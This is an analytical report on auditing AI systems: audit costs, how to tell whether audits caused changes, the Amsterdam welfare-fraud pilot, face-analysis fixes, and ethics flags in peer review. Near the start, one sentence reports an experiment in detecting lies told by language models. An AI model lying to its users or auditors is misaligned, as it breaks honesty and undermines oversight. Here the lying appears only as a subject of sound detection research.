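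AI can help auditors with less routine work, though people still have to check its output. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that four e-commerce practitioners who were shown records of AI-assisted audits needed more information before they could act on a finding. Four people in one industry are too few to show how much time such help saves overall.

Auditors can also save time by asking for less access. Given the results of Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment, an auditor who needs only a selection rate could drop a demand for the model's code in exchange for more queries, and save weeks of negotiation. This would be unwise if the auditor suspected the company of faking its answers. In another experiment, the researchers tried to detect lies told by language models. Initial access to the models' inner layers made the most difference, and further access did not always help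 with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

Ordinary users can also help with audits, which might make it affordable to involve people whom auditors usually leave out. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 users examined generative AI over three weeks, and ten industry practitioners reviewed the users' reports or the method. Users may notice harms that specialists miss, but specialists then have to sort the reports and test their claims. Volunteers who enjoy trying out chatbots may have little in common with the people a system harms most.

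### Too expensive compared with what?

O'Neil told the field scan's researchers that companies exist to make money and building fairness into their algorithms is expensive. Whether an audit is too expensive depends partly on how many people the system affects. Pymetrics's software handled about 4.2 million applications in four years, or roughly a million a year. If the audit's conclusions held for one year, the fee was about ten cents per application. AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours come to about a minute and a half for each of its 76,000 employees.

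Small organisations have a better case than large ones for saying they can't afford an audit, because many of the costs don't shrink with the number of users. A charity with 20 staff may have to find the same documents and negotiate with the same supplier as a large company. The European Commission put the cost of certification at 10% to 14% of the cost of developing a system, apparently for a system that cost about €165,000 to build. One solution is for the supplier to pay for a thorough audit of the common product, while each customer checks only how it uses the product and whether the product works on that customer's records.

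The price also has to be compared with the harm an audit might prevent. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and an undetected fault would do $2 million worth of harm. The audit pays for itself if it raises the chance of preventing that harm by more than

$100,000 / $2,000,000 = 5 percentage points

If the owner repairs only half the serious faults that auditors find, the audit needs a 10% chance of finding one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed to be worth its cost. The owner's willingness to act therefore matters as much as the auditor's skill. In the field scan, 80% of auditors had at some point recommended changes that were not made, and 65% said they lacked a commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time. Many clients would gain more from firmly committing to act on the results than from another two weeks of tests.

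A company has less reason to pay for an audit when other people bear the harm. When faulty software rejects a good applicant, the applicant loses a possible job, and the employer may never learn of the mistake. Fines can make the employer bear some of that loss. New York City can fine an employer $2,000 for using an unaudited tool for two days, slightly more than Langley's price for a year's audit, but the employer pays only if the city finds the violation and imposes the fine.

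## Which findings changed the systems

Organisations often don't follow auditors' recommendations, and those that change their systems after an audit may be responding to a lawsuit, a newspaper report or their own engineers instead. The changes in the earlier cases therefore need to be sorted by how well the audit explains each one.

### How to tell whether an audit caused a change

Four things together would be good evidence that an audit changed a system, though few cases have them all: a dated recommendation, a later change that matches it, a statement by the owner that the audit was the reason, and a similar system that was not audited and did not change.

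Dates are most useful for ruling out causes. ORCAA's audit can't be why HireVue dropped face analysis, because the company did so in March 2020, a month before the auditors started (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). The campaign group EPIC (2021) linked the change to its own complaint and wrote that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. The complaint came before the change, but that doesn't prove it was the cause.

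An owner's stated reason for changing a system also needs some caution. HireVue looked better if people thought it had followed an auditor's advice, while Spain's interior ministry had little to gain from crediting an audit it had dismissed.

Comparisons with unaudited systems are rare, but a second one exists for face-analysis software. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports an October 2019 test on photographs of 80 celebrities. For each product, the test measured the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups with the best and worst results.

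| Product | Gap when guessing gender | Gap when guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Earlier audits had publicly criticised Microsoft and Amazon for their errors on gender, but no such audit had tested either company on age or tested Clarifai at all. The gap on gender is small only at Microsoft and Amazon, which supports the idea that the audits prompted the repairs. But guessing age is harder than choosing between two genders, and Clarifai did better on age than Microsoft and Amazon, so audits don't explain every difference. Raji and her co-authors suggest that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that were audited.

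### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud detector

The link between a test and a decision is unusually clear in Amsterdam. In 2019 the city's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out benefit applications that needed investigation. The department had good reason to be careful, because a national scandal came to light that year in which the Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

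Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of the MIT Technology Review article, describes the safeguards. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city also assessed the effects on human rights and privacy. Its data-protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

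Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. Open Research Amsterdam thanks the council for "valuable input" on the design. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and should end.

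To measure fairness, the city used the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first version. It flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and was wrong about a third of them. It flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants and was wrong about 39.6% of them:

non-Dutch: 0.5304 × 0.3333 ≈ 17.7% wrongly flagged

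Dutch: 0.3458 × 0.3960 ≈ 13.7% wrongly flagged

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but against Dutch applicants by another common measure, the share of flags that are wrong. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

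To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to other applicants. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

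| | First model | After correction | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Almost equal | Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Sex | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Little change | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |

Before the pilot, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing cases. Neither claim held up when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in mid-2023. The model sent more people to be investigated than before and was no better at finding the applications that warranted investigation.

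The extra investigations have a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably expected too many problems. The city could have corrected this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The significance test used earlier for hiring software gives

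z = (0.122 − 0.100) / √(0.111 × 0.889 × (1/800 + 1/800)) ≈ 1.4

which is below 1.96. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, z would be about 2.1 and the gap would be significant.

### Was stopping a success?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

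The people involved still disagree about the decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, thought the model should never have scored real people, because correcting one bias can leave others in place, such as bias against migrant women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions it knew to be biased.

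The pilot succeeded as a test because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the results against aims it had set beforehand, and stopped when the model missed them. The earlier approvals look worse, since three reviewers had accepted a model that failed in use. The Participation Council had run no tests, but it had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier.

Berkers is right about the caseworkers, though. Amsterdam stopped using the model because of the finding about it, but by June 2025 the finding about the caseworkers had led to no known correction. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and had postponed it several times.

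The journalists published their investigation a year and a half after the decision, so their findings can't have caused it. The journalists may still have influenced it, because they had requested the city's documents in January 2023 and officials knew that outsiders were watching. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions growing political pressure. But the reason Groot Wassink gave was the bias that the city's own test had just found. Few other cases have such direct evidence that a finding changed a system.

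### Five kinds of outcome

This table sorts the main outcomes by what changed and rates the evidence that an audit caused each change. For Amsterdam, the audit is the city's own bias testing.

| Kind of outcome | Case | Evidence that the audit was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model or data | Face-analysis products made fewer errors on darker-skinned women | Fairly strong: dated notice and releases, two companies mentioned the audit, rough comparison group |
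| Changed model or data | Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers | Weak: no date or reason given |
| Changed model or data | Spain abolished VioGén's lowest risk level | Weak: the ministry gave other reasons, and the auditors had not recommended it |
| Changed interface or procedure | HireVue let its software score very short answers | Moderate: an analysis prompted by the audit led to it, but nobody checked the change |
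| Changed interface or procedure | Allegheny County adapted its screeners' training | Moderate: the county credited the reviewers |
| New documents or disclosure | AstraZeneca's business areas prepared procedures to show the auditors | Moderate: staff described the effect, but new EU rules were also coming |
| New documents or disclosure | Some New York employers published impact ratios | Strong: the law requires the audit and its publication |
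| Restricted or withdrawn use | Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check | Strong: the official cited the bias found in the pilot |
| Restricted or withdrawn use | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Weak: lawsuits and regulators were pressing it |
| Restricted or withdrawn use | Companies limited police use of face recognition | Weak: the change followed mass protests |
| No traceable change | Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest detector | None |
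| No traceable change | pymetrics's hiring models | None |

A change can have little value even when there is strong evidence of what caused it. New York's law clearly led to the published ratios, but job candidates gain little if the hiring tool stays the same. A finding with "no traceable change" may still have led the owner to fix the system without announcing it.

The rating also depends on how much time has passed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explains that new customers lost access to the gender feature in June 2022 and existing ones had a year to stop using it. That was more than four years after *Gender Shades*, long enough for many other things to have influenced the decision. Microsoft also stopped offering detection of smiles, facial hair and makeup, which the audit had not tested, so it was probably responding to a wider objection.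 It kept these abilities for some tools that help people with disabilities.

### Which auditors get results

Only some of the work reviewed by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) in *AI auditing* had led to consequences. The review covers 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. It goes well beyond ethics audits because it includes any independent assessment meant to hold someone accountable for an AI system.

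Journalists had the most impact. Birhane and colleagues credit investigations by The Markup and ProPublica with helping to end an algorithm for allocating livers that favoured rich patients in cities, and with inspiring a settlement that required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing. Campaign groups often succeeded in court. In Idaho, for example, the ACLU won an order that stopped an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear.

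Academics rarely asked for specific changes, and only 14% of the abstracts of their product audits mentioned accountability. Some of their work still had consequences. For example, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a large image collection, withdrew it after an audit.

The ranking deserves some caution because the researchers chose prominent organisations as their examples outside academia, which favours auditors with well-known successes. Newspapers also publicise the changes that follow their stories, while a consultancy's client may repair a fault in private. The review counts media coverage as an impact and does not compare audited systems with unaudited ones. Birhane and colleagues also get the order of events wrong in one case, placing HireVue's decision to stop face analysis after ORCAA's audit when it came before.

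Birhane and colleagues think that an audit's goal, target, scope and communication matter more than the type of auditor, and that auditors get further when they name a company and say what it should do. *Can AI be Accountable?* similarly concludes from the review that an audit needs a stated problem and a goal as well as a method.

### Ethics flags in peer review

Reviewers for ICLR, a large AI conference, can flag a paper for ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (September 2026) studied what people do after a paper is flagged. They found 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, traced 446 of them to later versions, and compared each version with the original concern.

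| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some authors made changes such as removing details that identified people or introducing a consent procedure. The researchers also read the full reviews of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the conference had rejected the paper. Only three authors agreed to an interview. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip".

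An ethics flag on a paper is only analogous to an audit. A paper doesn't make decisions about people, and the flag usually came from one of three to five reviewers who had read a manuscript, not from a team that had examined a product. Most of the research was finished by then. Authors could also take a rejected paper to a conference where nobody knew about the flag, while Amsterdam would have had to answer to the same residents and council. The study leaves out papers that authors abandoned and papers that the conference accepted, so 17% isn't the overall success rate of ethics flags. It also doesn't compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, some of whose authors would have changed their methods anyway.

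The study suggests that auditors should check whether an organisation has answered a criticism by changing its system or only by rewriting a document. A governance audit might record the rewritten document as an improvement, so somebody has to test the system again to find out whether it has changed. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper. An auditor could likewise ask for the previous audit's findings.

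### Conditions that seem to favour change

*Gender Shades* combined a specific finding, named companies, wide publicity and a repeat test, so it can't show which of these mattered most. Other cases had some of these conditions but ended differently.

A specific finding gives engineers something to repair, but it probably also needs to be serious to change a system. There is no record that pymetrics replaced the method of filling data gaps that its auditors had criticised. The weakness had not changed the result for the model they tested, so the company had little reason to hurry. A specific finding can also lead a company to fix the tested feature and neglect the rest, as the 29-point gaps on age suggest.

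Findings are also more likely to change a system if a named person or organisation can act on them. Groot Wassink had the authority to end Amsterdam's pilot and had to defend it before the city council. But an owner who believes in a system may agree with every criticism and still carry on as before. In Copenhagen, the ambulance service's own researchers helped write the panel's recommendations, yet there is no record that the service carried them out.

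Publicity worked well against companies that compete for the same customers, since each could lose business to a rival with a better product. Spain's interior ministry, which has no such rival, dismissed a public audit of VioGén. Amsterdam acted before any newspaper had published the pilot's results. Publicity may matter most when the people who learn of a fault can buy from another company or vote for someone else.

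Repeat tests make it harder to present a promised fix as a completed one. *Two-Face* (2021), another study of face-recognition products, notes that later audits found continuing disparities and different results at different times, and argues for regular outside audits. In Amsterdam, a second test overturned the reassuring result of the first. But a repeat test helps only with the question it repeats. Evaluators have repeatedly measured the accuracy and racial gaps of Allegheny County's tool, but nobody went back to check whether the ethicists' conditions had been met.

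The law can compel a system's owner to act. Birhane and colleagues cite the £12.7 million fine that Britain's data-protection regulator imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data. But New York's law has not led to any documented repair of a hiring tool, because it requires employers to publish a number but doesn't require them to improve it. The makers of face-analysis software faced no such law, yet they released better versions within about six months of the auditors' notice.
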